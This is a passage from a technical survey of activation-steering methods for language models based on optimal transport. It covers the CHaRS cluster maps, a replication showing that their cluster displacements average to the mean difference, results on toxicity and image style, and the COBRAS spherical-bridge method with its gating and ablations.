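The mapped states have the target mean, because the mean of the average destinations is the mean of all destinations. But averaging pulls destinations together, so the mapped states vary less than the target states and can land where there are no target states.

The earlier example with source numbers 0, 1, 2 and 5 and target numbers 4, 5, 9 and 10 shows this even with plain clusters. The natural clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {5} in the source and {4, 5} and {9, 10} in the target. The large source cluster has three quarters of the mass and each target cluster has only half, so the large cluster must split, with two thirds of its mass going to the lower target cluster, whose mean is 4.5, and one third to the upper one, whose mean is 9.5. Its average destination is 6.17, which is 5.17 above its own mean of 1. The number 5 moves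 up by 4.5. Shifting each number by its cluster's average displacement gives 5.17, 6.17, 7.17 and 9.5. Three of these four lie in the target's gap between 5 and 9, and the remaining squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 1.58, slightly more than the 1.50 that the mean shift leaves.

### The simplifications in CHaRS

The full formula requires a covariance matrix for every Gaussian, but a few thousand examples are too few to determine one in thousands of dimensions. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore simplify the formula in four ways.

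They replace the fitted mixture with k-means clustering, which divides each class into groups around their means, or centroids. The centroids serve as $a_i$ and $b_j$, and the shares of points in each cluster serve as $p_i$ and $q_j$.

They also assume that matched clusters have equal covariances, which reduces every Gaussian map $T_{ij}$ to the shift $b_j - a_i$. They tried giving each cluster its own variance per coordinate, but this didn't improve the results, possibly because they had too few samples.

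The third change is entropic regularization. Instead of the cheapest table, they compute the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|a_i-b_j\|^2 + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij} .$$

The second term favors tables that spread mass over many pairs. As $\varepsilon$ increases, the solution changes from a sharp coupling near the unregularized optimum to a blurred one near the independent coupling $P_{ij} = p_i q_j$, in which each source cluster sends mass to all target clusters in proportion to their sizes. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the solution by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix $e^{-\|a_i-b_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$ until they have the required sums. In large problems, regularization is useful mainly because it makes the solution faster to compute. A table with a few dozen rows takes almost no time to solve exactly, so here regularization matters mostly for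 how much it blurs the matching.

Finally, weights based on distance replace the probabilities $\rho_i(h)$. Each source cluster has one displacement, from its centroid to its average destination:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j P_{ij}\, b_j - a_i .$$

A state moves by a weighted average of these displacements, multiplied by the steering strength $\alpha$:

$$T_\alpha(h) = h + \alpha \sum_i w_i(h)\, D_i, \qquad w_i(h) = \frac{p_i\,\kappa_i(h)}{\sum_k p_k\,\kappa_k(h)}, \qquad \kappa_i(h) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|h-a_i\|^2}{\sigma\, r(h)}\Big).$$

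Here $r(h)$ is the median squared distance from $h$ to the source centroids, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how strongly the weights favor nearby clusters. This scaling is from the released code, and the paper gives a slightly different one. The weights $w_i(h)$ are called routing weights because they determine which displacements a state receives. With a single cluster per class, the construction reduces to adding the mean difference.

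Abdullaev and colleagues replace the cluster sizes $p_i$ in the routing weights with the row sums of $P$, arguing that this gives poorly matched clusters less influence. But the constraints on $P$ require its row sums to equal the cluster sizes, so the substitution changes nothing once Sinkhorn's algorithm has converged.

They also propose a variant, CHaRS-PCT, which keeps only the main directions in which the shifts $b_j - a_i$ differ from their average. With $K$ clusters per class, there are at most $2K-2$ such directions. Neither version needs much computation. In a speed test, Qwen2.5-7B processed 5,487 tokens per second with CHaRS and 5,493 with a single added vector.

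### Results on toxicity and image style

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues repeated the AcT experiment on RealToxicityPrompts, again with a trained classifier and a language model as judges.

| Model | Method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (language model) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
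| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

According to the classifier, CHaRS leaves 21% fewer toxic continuations than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, and 36% and 43% fewer on the two larger models. The difference on Gemma2-2B is within the variation between runs. CHaRS-PCT scores about the same as CHaRS.

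In Abdullaev and colleagues' table, CHaRS has slightly higher perplexity on Wikipedia and slightly lower MMLU accuracy than Linear-AcT on every model, although they write that it does not degrade general ability relative to Linear-AcT. On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT left 40% of the unsteered model's toxic continuations, compared with 23% in Rodríguez and colleagues' original AcT experiments. CHaRS left 26%, so part of its advantage may come from Linear-AcT performing unusually poorly here. More importantly, the toxicity experiment has no mean-difference baseline, so we can't tell from it what the clusters add.

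For images, Abdullaev and colleagues repeated AcT's style experiment on the generator FLUX.1, with 512 captions and the styles "cyberpunk" and "sketch". CHaRS induced the cyberpunk style most often at a strength of 0.8, where the images still matched their original captions well. Linear-AcT needed higher strengths, at which the match with the captions declined. In a study where 44 people compared pairs of images, they preferred the style of the CHaRS image 54% of the time for cyberpunk and 79% for sketch, and judged that CHaRS preserved the content better in 60% and 63% of comparisons. In one cyberpunk image, cars replaced the horses mentioned in the caption, which Abdullaev and colleagues count as preserved meaning because both are means of transport.

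### Cluster displacements always average to the mean difference

The coupling in CHaRS has less influence than the derivation suggests. Makarov shows that the displacements, weighted by cluster size, always average to the mean difference:

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = m_t - m_s .$$

This holds for every coupling whose rows add up to the source cluster sizes and whose columns add up to the target cluster sizes. To see why, multiply the definition of $D_i$ by $p_i$ and add up over the source clusters:

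$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i P_{ij}\Big) b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i = \sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i .$$

The second step uses the column sums. Since each centroid is the mean of its cluster, the average of the centroids weighted by cluster size is the mean of the whole class. The last expression is therefore $m_t - m_s$.

In the example with two clusters per class, the mean difference is 5. The table compares the optimal, independent and reversed couplings. The reversed coupling sends the number 5 to the lower target cluster and has the highest transport cost.

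| Coupling | Displacement of {0, 1, 2} | Displacement of {5} | Average weighted by size (3/4, 1/4) | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.17 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.83 |
| Independent | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Reversed | 6.83 | −0.5 | 5 | 3.17 |

The coupling changes how far each cluster moves but not the average movement weighted by cluster size. This is implicit in CHaRS-PCT, which writes each displacement as an average shift, equal to the mean difference, plus corrections.

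The identity requires the coupling to match the cluster sizes. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a related method that splits each class into the same number of k-means clusters, pairs the clusters one to one, and chooses a direction for each token from the resulting shifts. If paired clusters differ in size, their shifts generally do not average to the mean difference.

### Why routing decides the outcome

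Subtracting the identity from the formula for CHaRS gives, for a strength of 1,

$$T_1(h) - h - (m_t - m_s) = \sum_i \big(w_i(h) - p_i\big)\, D_i .$$

If a state's routing weights equal the cluster sizes, CHaRS shifts it by exactly the mean difference, regardless of the coupling. The coupling affects the shift only to the extent that the routing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

When the bandwidth is very large, the factors $\kappa_i(h)$ are nearly equal, so the cluster sizes almost entirely determine the routing weights. When it is small, a state receives mostly the displacements of the nearest clusters. Makarov proves a limit on this selectivity. At least half of the clusters are no farther from a state than the median distance, and among these, the largest $\kappa_i(h)$ is at most $e^{1/\sigma}$ times the smallest. This bound is about 2.7 at $\sigma = 1$, the released code's setting,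 and about 22,000 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

In practice the ratio at $\sigma = 1$ is even closer to 1. The released toxicity code averages the tokens of each text before clustering, so each of its four centroids is an average of many text averages. The centroids lie close together and far from the single tokens that the map acts on. Suppose the squared distances from a token to the four centroids are 100, 105, 110 and 115. The code takes the lower of the two middle values, 105, as the median. The nearest cluster's factor is then 1.15 times the farthest one's at $\sigma = 1$, and would be 4.2 times the farthest one's at $\sigma = 0.1$. Makarov measured ratios of 1.11 to 1.29 for the median token at the released settings. The average shift differed from the mean difference by at most 2.7% of its length.

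### CHaRS at its released settings

To see whether such small differences affect the generated text, Makarov steered two models with about two billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B from Google and Granite-3.1-2B from IBM. The maps came from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments. Each model then continued 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The main measure is the average probability of toxicity according to toxic-bert, a classifier trained on the same collection of comments. Without steering, this average was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite.

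In the first comparison, each method steered only the middle layer. With the released settings, CHaRS and mean-difference steering did not differ significantly in toxicity at strengths of 1, 2 or 3. At strength 2, the two methods produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

A test may find no significant difference between two methods only because it is too weak to detect one, so Makarov also ran equivalence tests comparing CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds the mean difference in every layer. In these tests, two methods count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin set in advance, here 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Makarov used the original CHaRS code and followed its procedure of steering every layer.

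CHaRS and Mean-AcT were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and two measures. Average toxicity was between 1.6% lower and 3.1% higher under CHaRS than under Mean-AcT, and the highest confidence limit was 6.3%. Perplexity differed by at most 0.3%. Scores from three other toxicity judges also showed no significant difference.

The toxicity margin is half the 21% advantage over Linear-AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues reported for CHaRS on Gemma2-2B. CHaRS showed no advantage over Linear-AcT in these runs either, though Makarov did not test the two for equivalence. The larger gains reported on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B remain unchecked.

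The runs may also differ from the original ones. Makarov fitted each method once and chose where to place the maps in Granite. Perplexity on Gemma rose 3 to 17 times as much as in the published results, though it was measured on different text. The result also depends on averaging the tokens of each text. When Makarov fitted the same settings on the last token of each comment, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the corresponding mean difference on Granite at strength 3.

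### A variant with narrow routing

The identity also suggests how to build a cluster map that differs from the mean difference. Makarov fitted one on about 30,000 single tokens per class, using 32 clusters, a sharp coupling and a bandwidth of 0.1. Most source clusters then send their mass to only one or two target clusters, and each token moves mainly with its nearest clusters, though the largest routing weight still averages about a third.

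The next table compares four maps with the mean difference fitted on the same kind of data. The toxicity columns compare methods at equal strength. The perplexity columns compare them at equal toxicity, with the mean difference applied at the strength where it matches the cluster map's toxicity. A negative number means the cluster map did better.

| Map | Strength | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: perplexity | Granite: toxicity | Granite: perplexity |
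|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released settings | 2 | +5% | +0.4% | +1% | +0.2% |
| | 3 | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Narrow routing, 32 clusters | 2 | −16% | −3.4% | −29% | −7.2% |
| | 3 | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Narrow routing, 4 clusters | 2 | −16% | −2.2% | −1% | −2.0% |
| | 3 | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant, 32 clusters | 2 | −22% | −1.8% | −14% | −2.2% |
| | 3 | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

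At strength 3, the mean difference removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. It left a toxicity of 0.025 on Gemma and 0.050 on Granite, compared with 0.015 and 0.020 for the map with narrow routing and 32 clusters. Over three random starts of k-means, the map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the mean difference on Gemma and 51 to 61% less on Granite. At strength 1, the differences were small and not significant.

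At equal strength, the cluster map produces somewhat less fluent text than the mean difference, with 17% higher perplexity on Granite at strength 3. But the mean difference would need a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity, and at those strengths its perplexity is higher than the cluster map's. The cluster map is therefore better only for users who want very strong steering, which reduces fluency with either method. On non-toxic prompts, strength 3 raised perplexity by 23 to 28% with the mean difference and by 25 to 37% with the cluster map.

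The advantage on Granite was also significant under two other classifiers, but on Gemma it was weaker. Under a classifier trained on offensive tweets, toxicity was only 9% lower at strength 3 and not significantly different at strength 2. Under one trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, it was 12% and 21% lower at the two strengths, but neither difference was significant. Makarov suggests that the gain on Gemma may consist largely of less profanity and fewer slurs. Toxic-bert was trained on the same comments as the maps, so the maps may also remove exactly what it detects.

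With toxic-bert, the advantage remained significant in 27 of the 28 comparisons Makarov ran across other layers, random starts and compressed models. The exception was an early layer of Gemma at strength 3, where the difference was only 1%.

### Strong regularization breaks the map

Narrow routing works only with a sharp coupling. The released code sets $\varepsilon$ to the median squared distance between source and target centroids. When Makarov used this value with narrow routing and 32 clusters, the text became repeated fragments at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. With a tenth or a hundredth of this $\varepsilon$, the text was about as varied as with the mean difference.

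Perplexity measured this failure poorly because repeated short words are easy to predict. On Gemma, it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 as the text got worse. Broken text also scores as less toxic, so a low toxicity score alone can make a failed map look successful.

The likely cause follows from the formula for the displacements. With this much regularization, the coupling is nearly independent, and every source cluster heads for the overall target mean, so $D_i \approx m_t - a_i$. If a state at centroid $a_i$ moves only with its own cluster, a strength of $\alpha$ sends it to about

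$$a_i + \alpha(m_t - a_i) = m_t + (\alpha - 1)(m_t - a_i).$$

At strength 1, this moves the states of every cluster near the same point, which erases the differences between clusters. At strength 3, each state ends up on the far side of the target mean, twice as far from it as it began. Wide routing avoids this because it averages over the clusters, so their differences mostly cancel. Makarov measured a much larger component perpendicular to the mean difference under the blurred coupling, which fits this account, but did not test whether that component causes the collapse.

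### Steering compressed models

Developers often quantize a model to save memory, storing its weights with fewer bits. This slightly changes the hidden states, so a map fitted on the original model might no longer suit the quantized one. Makarov tested two common formats, INT8 (eight bits per weight) and NF4 (four bits).

At strength 3, the map with narrow routing and 32 clusters still left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the mean difference on Gemma and 56 to 60% less on Granite. Refitting this map on the NF4 model did not leave significantly less toxicity than reusing the original map. According to the confidence intervals, any toxicity added by reuse is at most 14% of the toxicity that the mean difference leaves.

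The identity helps explain how cluster maps change under quantization. When Makarov refitted maps with wider routing ($\sigma = 1$) on the NF4 models, their average shift moved by 11 to 13% of its length, about as much as the mean difference did. The average shift has to follow the mean difference as long as the routing weights stay close to the cluster sizes. When the routing ignored cluster sizes, the average shift no longer had to do so, and restarting k-means with a different random seed was enough to move it by 12 to 29%.

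### A nearly constant map also wins

The advantage of narrow routing does not by itself show that different tokens need different shifts. Makarov also tested a map that moves all tokens almost identically, the last one in the table above, and at strength 3 it left about 30% less toxicity than the mean difference on both models. This map uses the same 32 clusters and coupling, but it has a bandwidth of 10 and leaves the cluster sizes out of the routing weights. Every token therefore moves by roughly the unweighted average of the 32 displacements, which generally differs from the mean difference, as in the example with two clusters.

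Part of this gain comes from a slightly larger shift. Along the mean difference, the nearly constant map moves tokens 10% farther on Gemma and 4% farther on Granite. Judging by how toxicity falls as the mean difference is applied more strongly, the extra distance alone would lower toxicity by just under a fifth on Gemma and by 5 to 8% on Granite. The rest presumably comes from the changed direction. The largest clusters contain mostly common words, while the clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated symbols. Giving every cluster the same weight therefore probably turns the shift towards removing profanity. A better single vector may achieve much of what the cluster map does.

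Narrow routing left significantly less toxicity than the nearly constant map on Granite, but not on Gemma. The two maps differ in both bandwidth and their use of cluster sizes, so even the Granite result does not isolate the benefit of treating tokens differently. Narrow routing also singles out toxic words less strongly than one might expect. In the direction of the mean difference, it moves words typical of toxic comments only 1 to 6% farther than a shift by the mean difference would, and function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less far. It also gives each token its own shift perpendicular to that direction, about 30 to 40% as long as the mean difference.

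Makarov lists several experiments that could settle the matter. One adds the narrow-routing map's average shift to every token, which would show whether the variation between tokens matters. Another keeps the clusters but pairs them differently, for example by sending each toxic cluster to the nearest non-toxic one or by drawing a random coupling with the same cluster sizes, to test whether toxicity steering benefits from optimal transport in particular. A third computes a separate mean difference within each cluster of tokens. Makarov had no human ratings and chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts used for the final results.

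The CHaRS team does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Shortly before Makarov's paper appeared, two of its members took part in another comparison of CHaRS with the mean difference. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model towards certain kinds of answers on multiple-choice questions, while the model was instructed to avoid them. The mean difference raised the average probability of hallucinated answers from 24% to 44%, but CHaRS raised it only to 26%. CHaRS did better for corrigible answers, in which an AI accepts correction (39% against 34%), and worse for answers that favor coordination with other AIs (36% against 40%). For answers that prefer immediate rewards, the two were nearly tied at 51% and 50%. Since CHaRS with one cluster is the mean difference, its poor result on hallucination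 must come from the clusters or from the choice of layer and strength, which relied on only 50 validation questions per behavior.

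## Transport along a path on a sphere: COBRAS

The maps described so far move a hidden state in a straight line, which usually changes both its length and its direction. COBRAS (Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering), which Dalili and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the length fixed and turns the state along a sphere in several small steps. It takes the direction of each step from a Schrödinger bridge, a randomized form of optimal transport. COBRAS beat the Gaussian map and Linear-AcT on every task and model tested, but the paper's ablations suggest that the transport contributes little to its advantage.

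### Why keep the length fixed

Within one layer, the hidden states of different texts have similar lengths. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues steered, the standard deviation of the length was at most 8.5% of its mean in every layer after the first three. A state of unusual length may therefore lie outside the region that later layers normally handle. SphericalSteer, an earlier 2026 method, avoids changing the length by rotating states towards the direction of the mean difference. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it rotates only states that lean far enough towards the undesired side.

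*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear classifiers recognized truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well from states rescaled to length 1 as from the original states, but did little better than chance from the length alone. So the direction of a state carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

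Keeping a state's length fixed can still do harm. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated states until their cosine with the concept direction was 0.7, making the rotated states 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. This may be because rotation shrinks the rest of the state's content. If a state starts at right angles to the concept direction, this rotation shrinks that content to 71% of its original size, and the extra length brings it back to 86%. Adding a vector to reach the same direction would leave the rest of the content intact and make the state 40% longer.

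### The most likely path between two distributions

Suppose you observe a large cloud of diffusing particles in one arrangement, and later in another that diffusion would almost never produce. In 1931, Erwin Schrödinger asked how the particles most probably got from the first arrangement to the second.

Let $Q$ be the distribution of paths under ordinary diffusion. *A survey of the Schrödinger problem* (Léonard, 2013) explains that the probability that $n$ particles behave like a sample from some other path distribution $P$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The most likely behavior is therefore the $P$ with the smallest divergence from $Q$ among those that match the two observed arrangements at the start and end. This $P$ is called the Schrödinger bridge.

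The divergence splits into one part for the pairs of start and end points and another for the paths between them. The second part is zero if particles diffuse as usual between their given endpoints, so only the coupling of the endpoints remains to be found. Diffusion with variance $\varepsilon$ carries a particle from $x$ to $y$ with a density proportional to $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\varepsilon)}$. Inserting this into the divergence shows that the best coupling solves the same entropically regularized problem that CHaRS uses between clusters, with $2\varepsilon$ as the regularization strength. As Garatti, Nenna and colleagues (2026), in *A PDE approach to Benamou–Brenier formula for the Schrödinger problem*, recount, the solution approaches optimal transport as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. It has the form

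$$P_{ij} = f_i\, g_j\, e^{-\|x_i-y_j\|^2/(2\varepsilon)},$$

and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors $f_i$ and $g_j$.

For example, let the source points be 0 and 1 and the target points 1 and 2, all with equal weight. Optimal transport sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. The bridge sends 99% of the mass along these two routes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 62% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 51% at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the coupling is almost independent.

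### From the bridge to a steering field

COBRAS first rescales the undesired examples' states $x_i$ and the desired examples' states $y_j$ to length 1. It then computes the coupling between all individual examples, using the angle between states as the distance.

A bridge consists of random paths, but a deterministic flow can reproduce its distribution at every moment. The velocity of this flow is the gradient of the logarithm of a ratio of two functions, which extend $g$ and $f$ from the endpoints to the times in between. COBRAS imitates this form with sums over the examples. At a state $h$ it moves in the direction

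$$v(h) = \sum_j w_j(h)\,\overrightarrow{h y_j} \;-\; \sum_i u_i(h)\,\overrightarrow{h x_i},$$

where $\overrightarrow{h y}$ is an arrow that starts at $h$, points along the sphere towards $y$, and is as long as the angle between them. The first sum attracts the state to desired examples, and the second repels it from undesired ones. Since COBRAS only imitates the flow and sets the step length separately, nothing guarantees that the steered states follow the desired distribution.

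The coupling enters through the weights. Those of the desired examples add up to 1 and satisfy

$$w_j(h) \;\propto\; k(h,y_j)\sum_i f_i\, e^{-d(x_i,y_j)^2/(2\varepsilon)}\, k(h,x_i),$$

where $d$ is the angle and $k$ is larger for examples closer to $h$. A desired example thus has a large weight if it lies near the state and also near undesired examples that resemble the state. The weights $u_i(h)$ follow the same pattern with the two sets exchanged.

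Dalili and colleagues proved that as $\varepsilon$ grows, $v$ approaches the gradient of the log-density ratio, which is the logarithm of the estimated density of desired states divided by that of undesired states. This gradient points in the direction in which the ratio rises fastest. For two Gaussians with identity covariance, the gradient is the difference between their means at every point. The proof uses the fact that angles never exceed $\pi$. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore makes all the factors $e^{-d^2/(2\varepsilon)}$ nearly equal, so the sum over $i$ is nearly the same for every desired example.

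The COBRAS paper presents this as a principled derivation of the objective behind many steering methods. But in this limit the coupling is independent and distances between the two sets no longer matter, so the log-density ratio is what remains of COBRAS without the transport.

### Controlling the strength

COBRAS adjusts the strength for each token. Let $m$ be the direction of the mean difference. The alignment factor is

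$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos(h,m)}},$$

with $\kappa = 20$ by default. The state travels a total angle of $T\,s(h)\,g\,\theta$ in ten steps, where $\theta$ is its initial angle to $m$, $T$ is the steering strength and $g$ is the gate. With $T = 0.65$ and an open gate, a state at right angles to $m$ travels 29 degrees. At a cosine of −0.05 it travels 53 degrees, and at +0.05 only 7.

The gate holds back steering on prompts unlike the fitting data. At the last token of the prompt, COBRAS computes a score that is low near both desired and undesired examples, then finds its percentile $r$ among the scores of reference prompts from the intended task. The gate is

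$$g = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big).$$

If $p = 0.7$, prompts up to the 70th percentile receive full steering, a prompt at the 85th percentile receives half, and a prompt that scores above every reference prompt receives none. The steering strength stays the same for the whole answer.

### Helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity

Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with seven other methods, including ODESTEER, the density-ratio method of Zhao and colleagues. In the table, helpfulness is the share of UltraFeedback prompts for which a reward model scored the steered answer higher than the unsteered one. Truthfulness is the share of TruthfulQA answers that two judge models rated both truthful and informative. Toxicity is the average Perspective score. The gate was off in these runs.

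| Task and model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Gaussian map | Linear-AcT | ODESTEER | SphericalSteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Falcon-7B | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 49.5% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 54.8% | 50.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 50.9% | 54.9% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.7% | 43.6% | 51.9% |
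| Truthfulness, Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| Toxicity, Falcon-7B | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
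| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.114 |

COBRAS has the best average in every row except toxicity on Falcon-7B, where the mean difference gives a lower toxicity score but makes the text far less fluent. Its lead over the second-best method is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Llama 3.1 8B. Dalili and colleagues also tuned the strength of COBRAS for each model, but did not do this for the Gaussian map, Linear-AcT or SphericalSteer.

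On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 45% to 83%, but the share of informative answers fell from 98% to 85%.

### What the gate does for other abilities

Strong steering towards truthful answers can ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Dalili and colleagues fitted four methods on TruthfulQA, then tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It uses only the distance from the prompt's state to its 32nd-nearest undesired example, without computing any transport.

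| Method | Truthfulness: no gate, simple gate | GSM8K: no gate, simple gate | MMLU: no gate, simple gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 61.0%, 58.6% | 15.8%, 48.9% | 59.8%, 61.6% |
| ODESTEER | 62.5%, 58.2% | 20.4%, 49.5% | 60.4%, 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5%, 61.7% | 1.0%, 47.3% | 45.5%, 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1%, 63.6% | 1.3%, 47.7% | 48.5%, 61.6% |

The unsteered model scores 48.7% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU. Without a gate, COBRAS almost completely destroys the model's ability to solve GSM8K's mathematics problems and does more damage than adding the mean difference. With the simple gate, all four methods keep both scores close to those of the unsteered model. COBRAS with its own gate does slightly better, at 64.8% on truthfulness and 48.6% on GSM8K. That gate also depends little on transport, because at the narrow bandwidth used, its score is determined mostly by the distances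 to the nearest desired example and the nearest undesired one.

A gate preserves these abilities by switching steering off. With $p = 0.7$, the average value of COBRAS's own gate was 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.00 on MMLU. Prompts for both tests include worked examples in a format unlike TruthfulQA's, so the gate may partly be detecting the format. Natural Questions, a set of search queries, is a harder test because Dalili and colleagues gave its prompts the same instruction as TruthfulQA's. The gate stayed half open on average for these prompts, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.6%, or to 60.3% with $p = 0.9$. Nobody has shown what happens when a mathematics problem is posed in TruthfulQA's format.

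The simple gate is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising the reference distance from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the distances among undesired examples lowered GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. COBRAS's gate changes more gradually, but it uses prompts for calibration, whereas the simple gate uses complete question–answer pairs. The difference in sensitivity therefore doesn't show that transport helps.

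### How much the transport contributes

The ablations on Llama 3.1 8B remove one component at a time from COBRAS with its own gate at $p = 0.7$.

| Variant | Truthfulness | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9% | 49.7% | 61.6% |
| Euclidean geometry | 61.5% | 15.1% | 61.6% |
| No alignment factor | 34.3% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
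| No alignment factor, same average step | 50.4% | 49.4% | 61.6% |
| No gate | 67.6% | 0.6% | 44.4% |

The coupling affects the direction only through the weights, and making these equal lowers performance by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. This is partly because the released settings set the bandwidth of $k$ to the largest squared distance between the state and any example in the set, so $k$ always lies between 0.61 and 1. The input can therefore change the relative weight of two examples by a factor of at most 2.7 from a fixed value. CHaRS has much the same problem with its wide routing.

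If the weights are equal and all examples lie at similar angles from the state, the field points along the sphere towards the direction of the mean difference. SphericalSteer turns states in the same direction, so COBRAS's advantage over it probably comes mostly from how far each state moves. Taking many steps helps somewhat. On Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps gave 68.5% and a single step gave 64.6%, while on Mistral-7B the difference was only 0.4 points.

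The alignment factor looks far more important, but the table exaggerates its effect because the constant strengths the factor replaces were too high. In a separate test without the gate, a constant factor of 0.5 reached 60.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 67.1% for the adaptive one. On Qwen2.5-7B the constant factor was better, at 71.2% against 68.4%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with SphericalSteer, whose results in that paper mix the effects of rotation and strength control.

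Weighing every example at every step also takes time. COBRAS slowed generation on Llama 3.1 8B by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered truthfulness by 1.8 points.

### Learned flows are not optimal transport

Other methods train a network to predict the velocity. Flow matching pairs source and target points, often at random, and draws a straight line between each pair. The network learns the average velocity of all the lines that pass through a given point at a given time. Following this velocity carries the source distribution to the target. However, *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) points out that averaging bends the paths where lines cross. The resulting pairing generally isn't the optimal transport pairing.

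Rectified flows retrain on the pairs that the first flow produced, to straighten the paths. This never raises the transport cost. *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* (Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon, 2025) gives counterexamples to an earlier paper's claim that the procedure finds optimal transport if the velocity must also be a gradient. In one, two small source clusters lie around $(-2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and two target clusters of the same shape lie around $(-2,-1)$ and $(2,1)$. The optimal map moves each cluster vertically by 2, for an average squared distance of 4, while moving each cluster horizontally by 4 gives 16. But the horizontal paths are straight and never meet, and their velocity is a gradient, so further training does not change them.

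In one dimension, a single round of rectification gives the optimal map, provided the velocity determines a unique path from each point. The same holds for independently paired Gaussians whose covariances have the same principal axes. Hidden states that form separate clusters are closer to the counterexample. With noise added at each round, the procedure converges to the Schrödinger bridge instead, but Hertrich and colleagues found that convergence can become very slow when the noise is small.

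A flow can also steer well without any transport objective. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a flow on up to 16,000 concepts to make the model produce suitable text. On concepts absent from training, the flow scored 1.015 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B on AxBench, a test that combines concept presence, instruction following and fluency. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.762. The learned paths were curved, and the training did not penalize long ones.

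## What the maps cost to estimate in high dimensions

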